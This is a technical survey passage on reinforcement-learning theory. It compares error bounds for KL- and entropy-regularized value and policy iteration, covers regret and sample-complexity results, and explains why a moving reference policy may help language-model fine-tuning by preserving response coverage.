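Suppose the errors are independent with mean zero. The average of $k$ of them is typically about $0.01/\sqrt{k}$, so the error term of the bound is $0.2/\sqrt{k}$. (The largest average over all states and actions is somewhat higher, by a factor that grows slowly with their number.) After 100 iterations the new bound is $4.55 + 0.02$, much worse than 1.8. It becomes better at about $k = 256$, where it is $1.78 + 0.01$. After 1,000 iterations it is 0.46, and it keeps falling toward zero. The error term is negligible throughout, so with independent errors the new bound's only real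 weakness is its slow start.

If the errors never change, averaging does not reduce them. The error term is then $20 \times 0.01 = 0.2$, which is still far below 1.8 because of the horizon factor alone. The term is at most 0.2 for any sequence of errors no larger than 0.01, since their average cannot exceed the largest of them.

This comparison overstates the penalty's benefit when the errors are constant. Unpenalized value iteration with the same error at every step converges to a fixed estimate that differs from its Bellman update by exactly that error. The argument from the proof above then applies to the unpenalized learner too, so its loss is also at most 0.2. The figure of 1.8 covers errors that vary between iterations and keep the estimates changing. These are the errors the theorem protects against, even when they do not average out.

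The difference between the bounds grows with the horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the floor falls from 198 to 2, but the start-up term is now about $45{,}500/k$ and takes about 4,600 iterations to fall below 10.

The theorem's guarantee improves as the penalty weight $\lambda$ decreases, provided $\lambda$ stays positive, because a larger $\lambda$ increases $v_{\max}$ without changing the error term. The start-up term is $401/k$ with $\lambda = 0.001$ and $955/k$ with $\lambda = 1$.

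### Random tabular problems

Vieillard and colleagues also ran the scheme on Garnets, which are randomly generated decision processes where each action leads to one of a few randomly chosen states. These were small enough to compute the true values, so the loss of each policy is known exactly. At every iteration, the learner drew one next state for each state-action pair from a simulator and used it in place of the expectation over next states. The resulting errors were large but had mean zero given the past.

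The learner stopped improving at some distance from the optimal policy without the penalty, but kept approaching it with the penalty, more slowly for larger $\lambda$. Both results agree with the theorem. The experiment meets all of the theorem's assumptions by design, since the learner stores a separate number for each state and action, updates the policy exactly and draws fresh samples every time. The results therefore show that the effect is strong enough to see in practice under these conditions, but not how often a neural network's errors behave like fresh noise.

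### Adding an entropy bonus

With an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$, the policy follows an exponentially weighted average of past estimates, and Theorem 2 of Vieillard and colleagues contains the corresponding average of the errors:

$$E_j = (1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{j}\beta^{\,j-i}\epsilon_i .$$

The loss after $k$ iterations is at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{\,k-j}\,\|E_j\|_\infty\Big]$$

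plus a start-up term that vanishes as $k$ grows. The horizon factor is squared again. This average forgets old estimates and so never settles down completely, because each new estimate has the same weight $1-\beta$ however long the learner has been running. The bound also measures loss in the problem with entropy bonuses included. By the standards of the original problem, the optimal policy for that problem may itself give up as much as $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$.

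If the errors are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of $E_j$ approaches

$$(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2\,(1 + \beta^2 + \beta^4 + \dots) = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2 .$$

For $\beta = 0.83$, averaging reduces the typical error to 30% of its original size, and for $\beta = 0.99$ to 7%. The typical error never reaches zero while $\tau$ is positive.

Davey and colleagues give a bound of the same form for value iteration without the KL penalty in the evaluation step, where only the entropy bonus remains. Their result makes the start-up term explicit. Writing $h_k$ for the weighted average of estimates, as before, $R_m$ for $r_{\max} + \gamma\tau\ln|A|$, and $u_k$ for the sum $\beta^k + \gamma\beta^{k-1} + \dots + \gamma^k$, they state that

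$$\|Q^*_\tau - h_k\|_\infty \;\le\; \gamma^{k+1}\|Q^*_\tau\|_\infty + R_m\,u_k + \sum_{j=0}^{k}\gamma^{\,k-j}\,\|E_j\|_\infty ,$$

and that the loss of the resulting policy is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the left side. The middle term shows what a heavier penalty costs. As long as $\beta$ is below $\gamma$, it shrinks roughly as $\gamma^k$, which is the rate of ordinary value iteration. Once $\beta$ exceeds $\gamma$, it shrinks only as $\beta^k$.

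The table compares the bounds for the example above, with $\lambda = 0.1$ wherever there is a penalty. The start-up figures with an entropy bonus come from Davey and colleagues' formula.

| Scheme | Floor, independent errors | Floor, constant errors | Iterations until the start-up term is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.8 | 1.8 | about 70 |
| Previous-policy penalty only | 0 | 0.2 | about 4,600 |
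| With entropy bonus, $\tau = 0.02$ ($\beta = 0.83$) | 0.60 | 2.0 | about 80 |
| With entropy bonus, $\tau = 0.001$ ($\beta = 0.99$) | 0.14 | 2.0 | about 770 |

A moderate $\beta$ of 0.83 cuts the error floor for independent errors to a third while barely slowing convergence. Raising $\beta$ to 0.99 cuts the floor by another factor of four, but the initial phase takes about ten times as long. If the errors are constant, the bound with an entropy bonus is no better than the bound without any penalty.

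### Policy iteration

Vieillard and colleagues analyzed only value iteration and left policy iteration open. In value iteration, the learner computes each estimate from the previous one, but in policy iteration, successive estimates concern different policies, so the proof needs another way to relate them.

Davey and colleagues connect them through policy improvement. With exact estimates, the new policy is at least as good as the old one everywhere, so $Q^{\pi_{k+1}}_\tau \ge Q^{\pi_k}_\tau$. With errors, it may be worse, but only by a limited amount:

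$$Q^{\pi_{k+1}}_\tau \;\ge\; Q^{\pi_k}_\tau - \delta_k, \qquad \delta_k = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,t+1}(P\pi_{k+1})^t P\,g_k .$$

Here $g_k = (\pi_{k+1}-\pi_k)\epsilon_k$, which in each state is the sum over actions of the change in probability times the error. It is positive if the update moved probability toward overrated actions. The series sums the discounted $g_k$ over the future states the new policy visits. An error common to all actions in a state again contributes nothing.

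The resulting theorem looks like the one for value iteration, with a slightly larger start-up term and a more complicated average:

$$E_j = (1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{j}\beta^{\,j-i}\big(\epsilon_i - \gamma P\pi_i(\epsilon_{i-1}+\delta_{i-1})\big).$$

Again the terms add up with their signs before the norm applies, and again the learner leaves the KL penalty out of the evaluation. (Davey and colleagues also prove a version for a policy that uses only a limited number of recent estimates.)

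The published lemma has a sign error in $\delta_k$, which the version above corrects to match the lemma's proof. The published proof of the theorem also derives an upper bound on $Q^*_\tau - h_k$ but treats it as a bound on the absolute value, although errors can push $h_k$ above $Q^*_\tau$. This gap is easy to close for policy iteration because no policy has a higher value than the optimal one. Therefore $q_i \le Q^*_\tau + \epsilon_i$, and $h_k$ can exceed $Q^*_\tau$ by at most the weighted average of the errors plus a term that decays as $\beta^k$. For value iteration, the same argument introduces errors weighted by the policies that came after them.

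### Mean-zero errors with an effect that is not

Even if every $\epsilon_k$ has mean zero given the past, the terms in $E_j$ that contain $\delta$ do not average out, because the new policy depends on the error.

Suppose a state has two equally good actions, A and B, the current policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and $\lambda = 0.5$ with no entropy bonus. If the learner overrates A by 0.2 and underrates B by 0.2, the update raises the probability of A to 0.69, so $(\pi_{k+1}-\pi_k)\epsilon_k = 0.19\times 0.2 + (-0.19)\times(-0.2) = 0.076$. If the errors are reversed, the update raises the probability of B instead, and the result is again 0.076. The errors have mean zero, but their effect on policy improvement is the same in both cases.

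This holds in general. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that an exact estimate would have produced. Neither $\pi'$ nor $\pi_k$ depends on $\epsilon_k$, so $(\pi'-\pi_k)\epsilon_k$ averages to zero. The remaining term, $(\pi_{k+1}-\pi')\epsilon_k$, is never negative, because adding an error to the estimates moves the softmax toward the actions whose estimates it raises most. For small errors, this term is about the variance of the error across the policy's actions, divided by $\lambda+\tau$. In the example this gives $0.04/0.5 = 0.08$, close to the exact figure.

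Squaring makes small errors much smaller, but the horizon factor amplifies the resulting bias. If the bias in each state is $b$, it adds at most $2\gamma b/(1-\gamma)^3$ to the error floor, counting both the bias in $\delta_{i-1}$ and the similar bias in $\pi_i\epsilon_{i-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, errors of 0.01, $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.001$, $b$ can reach 0.001 and its contribution can reach 1.8, which is as high as the floor without a penalty. Raising both $\lambda$ and $\tau$ tenfold lowers the contribution to 0.18 without changing $\beta$. Shrinking the errors to about a third of their size lowers the contribution by about the same amount.

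These are upper limits, reached only if the policy stays evenly divided between overrated and underrated actions. When one action has nearly all the probability, the variance across actions is close to zero, and so is the bias. Still, the averaging result is weaker for policy iteration than for value iteration with the penalty in the evaluation step. In that form of value iteration, the soft maxima cancel, which removes the policies from the sum and leaves only the errors. In policy iteration, the absolute size of $\lambda$ matters as well as its ratio to $\tau$, because a heavier penalty makes the policy respond less to each error.

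### Regret over a whole run

One can avoid this bias by bounding regret instead. The bounds so far concern the latest policy, but when a learner has to collect reward while it learns, the total matters. Its regret after $T$ steps is the total reward an optimal policy would have collected on average minus the total the learner did collect.

*Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* analyzes the regret of Politex, the algorithm that follows a softmax of the sum of all its estimates. The setting is undiscounted, and the aim is a high average reward per step. The analysis assumes that the influence of the starting state decays geometrically under any policy. Politex runs in $K$ phases of $L$ steps each, for a total of $T = KL$ steps, and keeps its policy fixed within a phase.

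For each phase, the gap between the average reward of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and that of $\pi_k$ equals the expected value of

$$Q^{\pi_k}(s,\pi^*) - Q^{\pi_k}(s,\pi_k)$$

over the states that the *optimal* policy visits. Here $Q(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi$. Replacing the true values by the estimates splits the total into the regret of mirror descent on the estimated values, which grows as $L\sqrt{K}$ whether or not the estimates are right, and the estimation errors. The weights on the errors come from $\pi^*$ and from $\pi_k$. The learner chose $\pi_k$ before it made the estimate $q_k$, so neither policy depends on $\epsilon_k$, and errors with mean zero keep a mean of zero. The learner's response to the errors is already part of the mirror descent term.

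The earlier analysis of Politex added up the sizes of the errors from each phase. An estimate from $L$ steps typically has an error of order $1/\sqrt{L}$, so all $K$ phases together contribute $KL/\sqrt{L} = T/\sqrt{L}$. Longer phases reduce this term but increase the mirror descent term, which equals $\sqrt{TL}$. The best choice is $L = \sqrt{T}$, which makes the regret grow as $T^{3/4}$.

The newer analysis instead uses the error of the running average and assumes that it falls as $1/\sqrt{K}$, the rate for independent noise. This error then contributes $KL/\sqrt{K} = L\sqrt{K}$ to the regret, so long phases no longer help, and the regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$ apart from a factor that depends on the phase length. This result also required a tighter bound on the difference between the rewards collected and their long-run averages. Ignoring constants, the regret after a million steps is about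 1,000 instead of 32,000.

The result depends mostly on the assumption about the average. The analysis shows that this assumption can hold when the true Q-function of every policy is linear in known features, which rules out the systematic error that poorly chosen features would cause. Low regret means that the policies were good on average over the run, which does not guarantee that the last one is good.

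### How many samples a near-optimal policy takes

Sample complexity allows a comparison with the best that any algorithm could do. Suppose the learner can ask a simulator for a random next state after any action in any state. How many queries does it need to find a policy whose loss is at most $\Delta$, with high probability? Every algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\Delta^2}$$

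queries in the worst case, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With 100 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, this comes to 40 million, apart from a constant. Q-learning, the standard algorithm that updates one table of action values from samples, needs one more horizon factor even to find accurate values, which is ten times as many queries here.

Earlier algorithms that stored only values, not a transition model, removed the extra factor through variance reduction. In each of several rounds, they used many samples to form a reference estimate, then estimated only small changes relative to it. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Kozuno, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves that value iteration with a KL penalty and an entropy bonus reaches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, without variance reduction, when $\Delta$ is small enough.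 The algorithm uses a new batch of samples at each iteration, so its errors have mean zero given the past.

Their main proof takes both $\lambda$ and $\tau$ to zero while holding $\beta$ fixed, so each policy is greedy with respect to a weighted sum of past estimates. The result also holds for positive weights if they are small. The choice of $\beta$ depends on what the learner returns at the end:

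- With $\beta = \gamma$, the learner needs on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ iterations, ignoring logarithms, with about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\Delta^2)$ samples per state-action pair in each. The guarantee is for a policy that changes over time, taking its first action from the last policy, its next from the one before, and so on. It holds for $\Delta \le \sqrt{1-\gamma}$.
- With $\beta = 1-(1-\gamma)^2$, the learner needs about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ iterations and $1/((1-\gamma)\Delta^2)$ samples per pair in each. The guarantee is then for the last policy alone, and holds for $\Delta \le 1-\gamma$.

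In both cases the product has three horizon factors. For $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of $\beta$ are 0.9 and 0.99, and the corresponding limits on $\Delta$ are 0.32 and 0.1.

Averaging accounts for only part of the result. With $M$ samples per pair, each estimate has a sampling error of order $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt{M})$. Averaging multiplies this error by about $\sqrt{1-\beta}$, so putting more weight on the past makes the learner more robust to sampling noise. For $\beta = \gamma$, averaging alone leaves the loss too high by a factor of $\sqrt{1/(1-\gamma)}$. Kozuno and colleagues remove this factor by using the fact that the randomness of a return cannot be at its maximum at every step. The return is bounded, so its total variance is too, and the standard deviations along a trajectory add up to at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)^{-3/2}$, whereas assuming the worst case at every step would give $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$.

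Without the entropy bonus, the start-up term falls only as one over the number of iterations, so the learner needs about $1/((1-\gamma)^2\Delta)$ iterations and has fewer samples for each. Kozuno and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that the algorithm is still near-optimal in this case, but only for $\Delta \le (1-\gamma)^2$, or 0.01 in the example. Even with the bonus, the range of $\Delta$ is narrower than for most competing algorithms, some of which are near-optimal for $\Delta$ as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. It is an open question whether the narrower range reflects a weakness of the algorithm or of the analysis.

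*Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Lan, 2026) reaches the same near-optimal rate with a related method that alternates mirror descent updates of the policy with updates of the values. The method works with any convex regularizer, but it uses variance reduction, so its sample complexity is not evidence that averaging alone would be enough. With a strongly convex regularizer, such as an entropy bonus, the number of samples per state-action pair is of order $1/((1-\gamma)^5\Delta)$. This is better than $1/((1-\gamma)^3\Delta^2)$ when $\Delta$ is below $(1-\gamma)^2$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\Delta = 0.001$, the method needs $10^8$ samples per pair instead of $10^9$, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

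Jia and Lan also consider a slightly wrong simulator. If its transition probabilities are off by a total of at most $\rho$ for each state and action, their method still finds a policy with a loss of order $\rho/(1-\gamma)^2$, and more samples do not reduce this loss. The bound of Vieillard and colleagues gives the same order. A wrong simulator distorts each evaluation by up to about $\rho/(1-\gamma)$, and the distortion recurs at every iteration. Their bound then multiplies the average error by $2/(1-\gamma)$.

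## Worst-case bounds in which the penalty only slows learning

Other theorists bounded the loss of nearly the same learners using only the size of each error. In their theorems, a heavier previous-policy penalty never lowers the error floor, sometimes raises it, and makes the learner take longer to reach it.

### Regularization that does no harm

*A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin, 2019) studies a broad class of regularizers, including entropy bonuses and KL penalties, for any number of Bellman steps between policy updates. Its bound on error propagation is no worse than the one without regularization, but also no better. An entropy bonus replaces the maximum over actions in the Bellman operator with a soft maximum, and the new operator still shrinks the distance between any two value estimates by a factor of $\gamma$. The standard proof, which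 counts each error by its size, therefore still applies.

*On the Convergence of Approximate and Regularized Policy Iteration Schemes* (2019) treats regularization as one more error. A regularized learner chooses a policy that is slightly worse than the greedy one by its own estimates, and it evaluates that policy with a bonus or penalty that is not part of the reward. The paper adds both discrepancies to the errors in the standard bound. If the regularizer shrinks fast enough, the learner converges to the optimal values at the same rate as an exact learner without regularization. A penalty can at best become harmless in this kind of analysis. The argument also requires the regularizer to be bounded over all policies. A KL penalty toward the previous policy has no fixed bound, because it can become very large when that policy gives an action almost zero probability.

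### Policy iteration with errors of bounded size

The most detailed results are in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (Cen, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) and *Policy Mirror Descent for Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Cen and colleagues, 2021). The natural policy gradient method adjusts the gradient for how strongly each parameter affects the policy. When the learner stores a separate logit for every state and action, the natural policy gradient update is the same as the penalized update with an entropy bonus.

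Both papers study policy iteration. The evaluation step includes the entropy bonus but not the KL penalty, as in the analysis of Davey and colleagues. The only assumption about the errors is that $\|\epsilon_k\|_\infty \le \delta$ at every iteration. Zhan and colleagues also allow for an inexact policy update, which adds to the floor and which the formulas here leave out. In the notation used so far, both papers arrive at

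$$\|Q^*_\tau - Q^{\pi_{k+1}}_\tau\|_\infty \;\le\; \gamma\,C_1\big[1-(1-\beta)(1-\gamma)\big]^k + \frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(1+\frac{\gamma\lambda}{\tau}\Big).$$

The constant $C_1$ depends on the starting policy. The second term is the error floor. Both the floor and the factor in square brackets are smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where the floor is the familiar $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)^2$ and the factor is $\gamma$. The table shows how they grow with $\lambda$ for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

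| $\lambda/\tau$ | $\beta$ | Factor per iteration | Iterations to shrink the first term a hundredfold | Error floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 44 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.950 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.983 | 274 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.999 | about 4,650 | 164 |

The floor goes to infinity as $\tau$ goes to zero with $\lambda$ fixed, so these theorems give no guarantee for a learner that uses only the previous-policy penalty. The bound of Vieillard and colleagues is strongest in that case.

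Zhan and colleagues prove a second floor for regularizers that are strongly convex, meaning that they curve by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Entropy qualifies, and so does a KL penalty toward a fixed reference. The floor is then

$$\frac{\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big(2+\frac{\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)\tau}\Big),$$

which does not depend on $\lambda$ at all. It is lower than the first floor whenever $\delta < 2(\lambda+\tau)$. With $\tau = 0.02$ it is 0.585 for every $\lambda$, about a third of the standard 1.8, and this holds for any errors of size up to 0.01. The entropy bonus is responsible for the whole improvement. It has its own cost in the original problem, at most $\tau\ln|A|/(1-\gamma)$, or 0.28 with four actions, but the total is still only 0.86.

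With a smaller bonus, $\tau = 0.001$, the first floor is the better one at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals 1.8. It rises with $\lambda$, reaching 8.3 at $\lambda = 0.004$. Beyond that point the second floor is better, and the guarantee stays constant as $\lambda$ increases. So for entropy, the best available floor is either constant in $\lambda$ or rises and then levels off.

### How much the penalty slows learning

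The slowdown is easiest to see in one-step problems. Cen and colleagues begin with a single state and $\gamma = 0$, where the best policy is a softmax of the rewards at temperature $\tau$. With exact rewards, the learner reaches this policy in one update if there is no previous-policy penalty. When the penalty is added, the gap between the learner's log-probabilities and the optimal ones, apart from a constant, shrinks by a factor of $\beta$ per update.

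In the earlier example of two actions whose values differ by 0.2, with $\tau = 0.1$, the unpenalized learner reaches its final probability of 0.88 for the better action after one update. A learner with $\lambda = 0.5$ that starts from an even choice reaches only 0.74 after four updates, and it needs 26 updates to close 99% of the initial gap to the final log-odds.

In longer problems, exact policy iteration without the penalty can also converge faster near the optimum. Cen and colleagues prove that its convergence is quadratic once the policy is close enough, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles at each iteration. A learner with a fixed positive $\lambda$ cannot generally match this, because each update keeps a share $\beta$ of the old average and therefore of that average's distance from the optimum.

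The rates in the table nevertheless exaggerate the slowdown. Davey and colleagues' start-up term for the same scheme shrinks roughly as the larger of $\gamma^k$ and $\beta^k$. For $\beta = 0.83$, this gives the ordinary rate of $0.9^k$ rather than $0.983^k$. For $\beta = 0.99$, a hundredfold reduction takes about 460 iterations instead of 4,650. Both results are upper bounds on the same quantity, so the learner is at least as fast as the tighter bound guarantees.

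### Where the factor in the floor comes from

The first error floor has two sources. The average $h_k$ contains errors, which enter the proof as $2\delta$, and an update based on wrong estimates can make the policy worse. Cen and colleagues show that a single update can lower the true Q-function by at most $2\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$.

A drop of this kind matters more when the learner has a long memory. The average covers about $1+\lambda/\tau$ estimates, and if every recent update made the policy worse, the older estimates describe policies better than the current one. The average can then overstate the current policy's value by $1+\lambda/\tau$ times the largest drop. Adding both sources and multiplying by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ gives

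$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big[2\delta + \Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{\tau}\Big)\frac{2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}\Big],$$

which is the first floor in another form. It is pessimistic for large $\lambda/\tau$, since it supposes that policies keep getting worse by the maximum amount throughout a long window.

With an entropy bonus, small errors change the policy only slightly, and the largest drop in the second result of Zhan and colleagues is $\gamma\delta^2/((1-\gamma)(\lambda+\tau))$. A heavier penalty shrinks each drop by the same factor by which it lengthens the memory, so $\lambda$ cancels from the second error floor, since $(1+\lambda/\tau)/(\lambda+\tau) = 1/\tau$.

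### Why a uniform bound cannot register cancellation

A theorem that assumes only $\|\epsilon_k\|_\infty \le \delta$ must hold for every sequence of errors within that limit, including one with the same error $e$ at every iteration. The weighted average of that sequence is $(1-\beta^{k+1})e$, which approaches $e$ for any $\beta$ below 1, so averaging removes none of the error in the limit. The theorem's bound must be large enough to cover this case, even if the errors in almost all other sequences cancel.

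After the start-up phase, the learner in the one-step problem follows a softmax of the true rewards plus an average of the errors. That average is never larger than $\delta$, so the penalty cannot make the worst case worse. Nor does it help, because any error that an unpenalized learner could suffer in its latest estimate can recur at every iteration, and averaging then leaves it unchanged. The worst-case floor is therefore the same for every $\lambda$, but the learner reaches it fastest with $\lambda = 0$.

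Making the assumption probabilistic does not help if it still bounds the size of each error. Zhan and colleagues note that their theorem also holds on average if $\delta$ bounds the *expected* norm of the error and $\delta^2$ bounds the expected squared norm. But an error that is $+0.01$ or $-0.01$ with equal probability has mean zero and an expected absolute value of 0.01, because the norm removes the sign before the expectation is taken.

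Cen and colleagues' own estimate of the number of samples gives an idea of the price. They suppose that the learner draws fresh samples from a simulator at every evaluation, which are the best possible conditions for cancellation, but they use only the resulting bound on each error. To evaluate one policy to within $\delta$, the learner needs on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\delta^2)$ samples per state-action pair. A final loss of about $\Delta$ requires $\delta$ to be of order $(1-\gamma)^2\Delta$, which adds four horizon factors, and the number of iterations adds another. The total is of order

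$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^8\Delta^2}.$$

The lower limit for any algorithm has three horizon factors instead of eight, which makes a factor of $10^5$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. Cen and colleagues call their eight-factor bound "extremely crude" and leave open whether the method can reach the lower limit. Kozuno and colleagues later obtained a near-optimal result for value iteration, but only part of the improvement comes from averaging.

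### Both sets of theorems are true

Davey and colleagues write that the results of Cen and Zhan contradict those of Vieillard and colleagues. Strictly speaking, they do not. All of them are upper bounds, and an upper bound that rises with $\lambda$ does not imply that the loss rises with it. The link between them is the triangle inequality. For any errors of size at most $\delta$,

$$\Big\|(1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{j}\beta^{\,j-i}\epsilon_i\Big\|_\infty \;\le\; (1-\beta)\sum_{i=0}^{j}\beta^{\,j-i}\|\epsilon_i\|_\infty \;\le\; \delta .$$

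The left side is the quantity in the averaged bounds and the right side is the one in the worst-case bounds.

One can even put the average into the worst-case proof. The learner acts on $h_k$, which contains the errors only through their weighted average $E_j$, the expression on the left. The argument for the second floor therefore still works if the largest norm of $E_j$ replaces $\delta$ in the first of its two parts:

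$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big[2\max_j\|E_j\|_\infty + \frac{\gamma\delta^2}{(1-\gamma)\tau}\Big].$$

If the errors never change, this is again the floor from Zhan and colleagues. If they are independent with mean zero, a larger $\beta$ shrinks the first part, but the second part remains because it comes from the policy's response to each error, which does not change sign when the error does.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.02$, the two parts contribute 0.18 and 0.405 to the floor. Setting $\lambda = 0.1$ reduces the typical independent error to 30% of its size, which lowers the floor from 0.585 to about 0.46. When the errors are a tenth as large, the floor falls by more than half, from 0.022 to about 0.0095. So in policy iteration, averaging helps most when the errors are small relative to the entropy bonus.

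The triangle inequality guarantees only that the average error is no larger than the *largest* error, so the average can exceed the latest one. If a learner makes one bad estimate and then only good ones, the unpenalized policy no longer depends on the bad estimate after the next update. With the penalty and $\beta = 0.83$, the bad estimate has a weight of 17% at first and 7% five updates later. A learner whose estimates improve steadily may therefore do better if it discards the old ones.

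However, $\lambda = 0$ is not always best under a uniform limit on the errors. For value iteration without an entropy bonus, the penalty lowers the floor in Vieillard and colleagues' bound from 1.8 to 0.2, even if no errors cancel. Cen and Zhan's results do not cover this scheme, so whether the penalty helps in the worst case depends on the algorithm as well as on the assumption about errors.

When only the size of the errors is known, the theorems of Cen and Zhan are the safer guide to entropy-regularized policy iteration, and they give no reason to add a previous-policy penalty. The penalty may still help, but theorems that use only the size of the errors can't show it. The averaged bounds can show a benefit, but only if the average error is also known to be small.

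### The reply and the rejoinder

Davey and colleagues reply that a uniform worst-case error discards the averaging effect. They call the bound "less interesting" because its smallest floor and fastest rate always occur without the KL penalty, although the entropy floor that does not depend on $\lambda$ is the same with or without it. Their theorems keep the signed sum of errors, so they can represent a benefit from the penalty if there is one.

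This is a good reason to prefer the averaged form, but it does not prove the benefit. Davey and colleagues assume nothing about how successive errors are related, and they write only that "there is a hope that the evaluation errors will cancel each other". A defender of the worst-case reading can answer that nothing guarantees independent errors. Fresh samples make the sampling part of the error independent, but a function class that cannot represent the true values may miss them in the same way at every iteration. The penalty may even encourage this by keeping successive policies similar, so that the learner has to fit nearly the same function each time and makes nearly the same errors.

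## The view that a moving reference helps optimization

A learner that knows the exact reward of every response has no errors to average. Huang and colleagues argue that a moving reference can help even this learner, because it makes each policy update easier to carry out. The averaging theorems assume that the learner solves the penalized maximization exactly, but a language model can only approach the solution by taking gradient steps on its weights. The number of steps it needs can depend heavily on the reference policy.

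### Response coverage

Huang and colleagues work with the one-step formulation and measure the quality of a policy by its response coverage,

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x\,|\,x)}\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of responses to the prompt $x$ with the highest reward. For a single prompt, this is the average number of responses one has to sample to get an optimal one, so a lower number is better. A base model that succeeds once in 100 tries on every prompt has a coverage of 100. Hard prompts dominate the average: if a model succeeds half the time on 99% of prompts and once in a million tries on the rest, its coverage is about 10,000.

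Without any training, one can draw $N$ responses from the base model and keep the best. This misses the optimal responses with probability at most $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}/N$. Huang and colleagues look for training algorithms they call coverage-preserving, which can reach any target loss $\Delta$ with a number of samples and gradient steps that grows at most polynomially in $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}}$, $1/\Delta$ and the complexity of the policy class. This is difficult because a learner in training samples from its current policy, whose coverage may have become much worse than the base model's.

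### How coverage collapses

REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, performs gradient ascent on the expected reward. For a policy with a separate logit for each response, an exact gradient step of size $\alpha$ adds

$$\alpha\,\pi(i)\,\big(r(i) - \bar r\big)$$

to the logit of response $i$, where $\bar r$ is the current mean reward. Because of the factor $\pi(i)$, a rare response gains little from each step, however good it is.

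Huang and colleagues prove that this can be disastrous. Their example has one prompt, a best response with reward 1, a runner-up with reward $1-3\Delta$, and about $1/\Delta$ other responses with reward 0. The base model gives the best response probability 1/6 and the runner-up 1/3, and spreads the remaining half over the others. The mean reward is about 0.5, so the first step adds $0.083\alpha$ to the best response's logit and $0.167\alpha$ to the runner-up's. This increases the runner-up's lead, so its next gain is even larger.

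The expected reward rises at every step of this phase because the runner-up takes probability from the worthless responses, but the runner-up takes probability from the best response almost as fast. In the proof, the best response never has more than about four times the combined probability of the worthless ones, which shrinks exponentially. Once the runner-up has nearly all the probability, the best response's reward is only $3\Delta$ above the mean, and the gradient multiplies this small difference by the best response's tiny probability.

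The theorem holds for $\Delta \le 1/64$ and $\alpha \le 1/5$. If the learner stays within $\Delta$ of the best reward from step $T$ onward, then its coverage exceeded $\tfrac17 e^{1/(4\sqrt\Delta)}$ at some earlier step, and

$$T \ge \frac{e^{1/(4\sqrt{\Delta})}}{630\,\alpha\sqrt{\Delta}} .$$

For $\Delta = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, coverage goes from 6 to more than 10 billion, and the learner needs at least 57 billion steps. Sampling from the base model would produce the best response after six tries on average.

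A penalty toward a fixed base model does not prevent this, whatever its weight. In the example, the learner can stay within $\Delta$ of the best reward only if $\tau$ is at most about $2.2\Delta$. When a response's probability falls by a factor $F$, the penalty in effect adds a bonus of $\tau\log F$ to its reward. If $\Delta = 0.0001$, the bonus for a millionfold drop is at most about 0.003, and the gradient again multiplies this bonus by the response's probability.

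The practical importance of the theorem is less clear. For $\Delta = 0.01$, the bound on coverage is 1.7, which is uninformative because coverage starts at 6. The stalled policy also loses only about $3\Delta$, because the runner-up is nearly as good as the best response. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) had already proved a lower bound on convergence time in richer problems that is doubly exponential in the horizon factor, also with exact gradients. The new example needs only a single prompt and a base model with good coverage.

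### What resetting the reference changes

Huang and colleagues' remedy, approximate policy mirror descent, works in rounds:

1. The learner makes its latest policy $\pi_t$ the reference. In the first round, this is the base model.
2. It takes gradient steps to increase the expected reward minus $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$. The exact maximizer, the target of the round, is proportional to $\pi_t e^{r/\lambda}$.
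3. It stops after a set number of steps and starts the next round from the policy it has reached.

The target adds $r(i)/\lambda$ to the logit of each response $i$, without scaling it by $\pi(i)$. The probability of the best response relative to the runner-up therefore rises in every round, however rare the best response is, and the target always gives the optimal responses at least as much probability as $\pi_t$ does.

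A heavy penalty also keeps the target close. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 1$, no response becomes more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely in one round, or less than $1/e$ times as likely. This matters because of an inequality that Huang and colleagues prove for the penalized objective $J_t$, when the logits are linear in the parameters $\theta$:

$$J_t(\pi^{\mathrm{target}}) - J_t(\pi) \;\le\; \frac12\,\max_y\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{target}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\;\big\langle \nabla J_t(\pi),\, \theta^{\mathrm{target}}-\theta\big\rangle .$$

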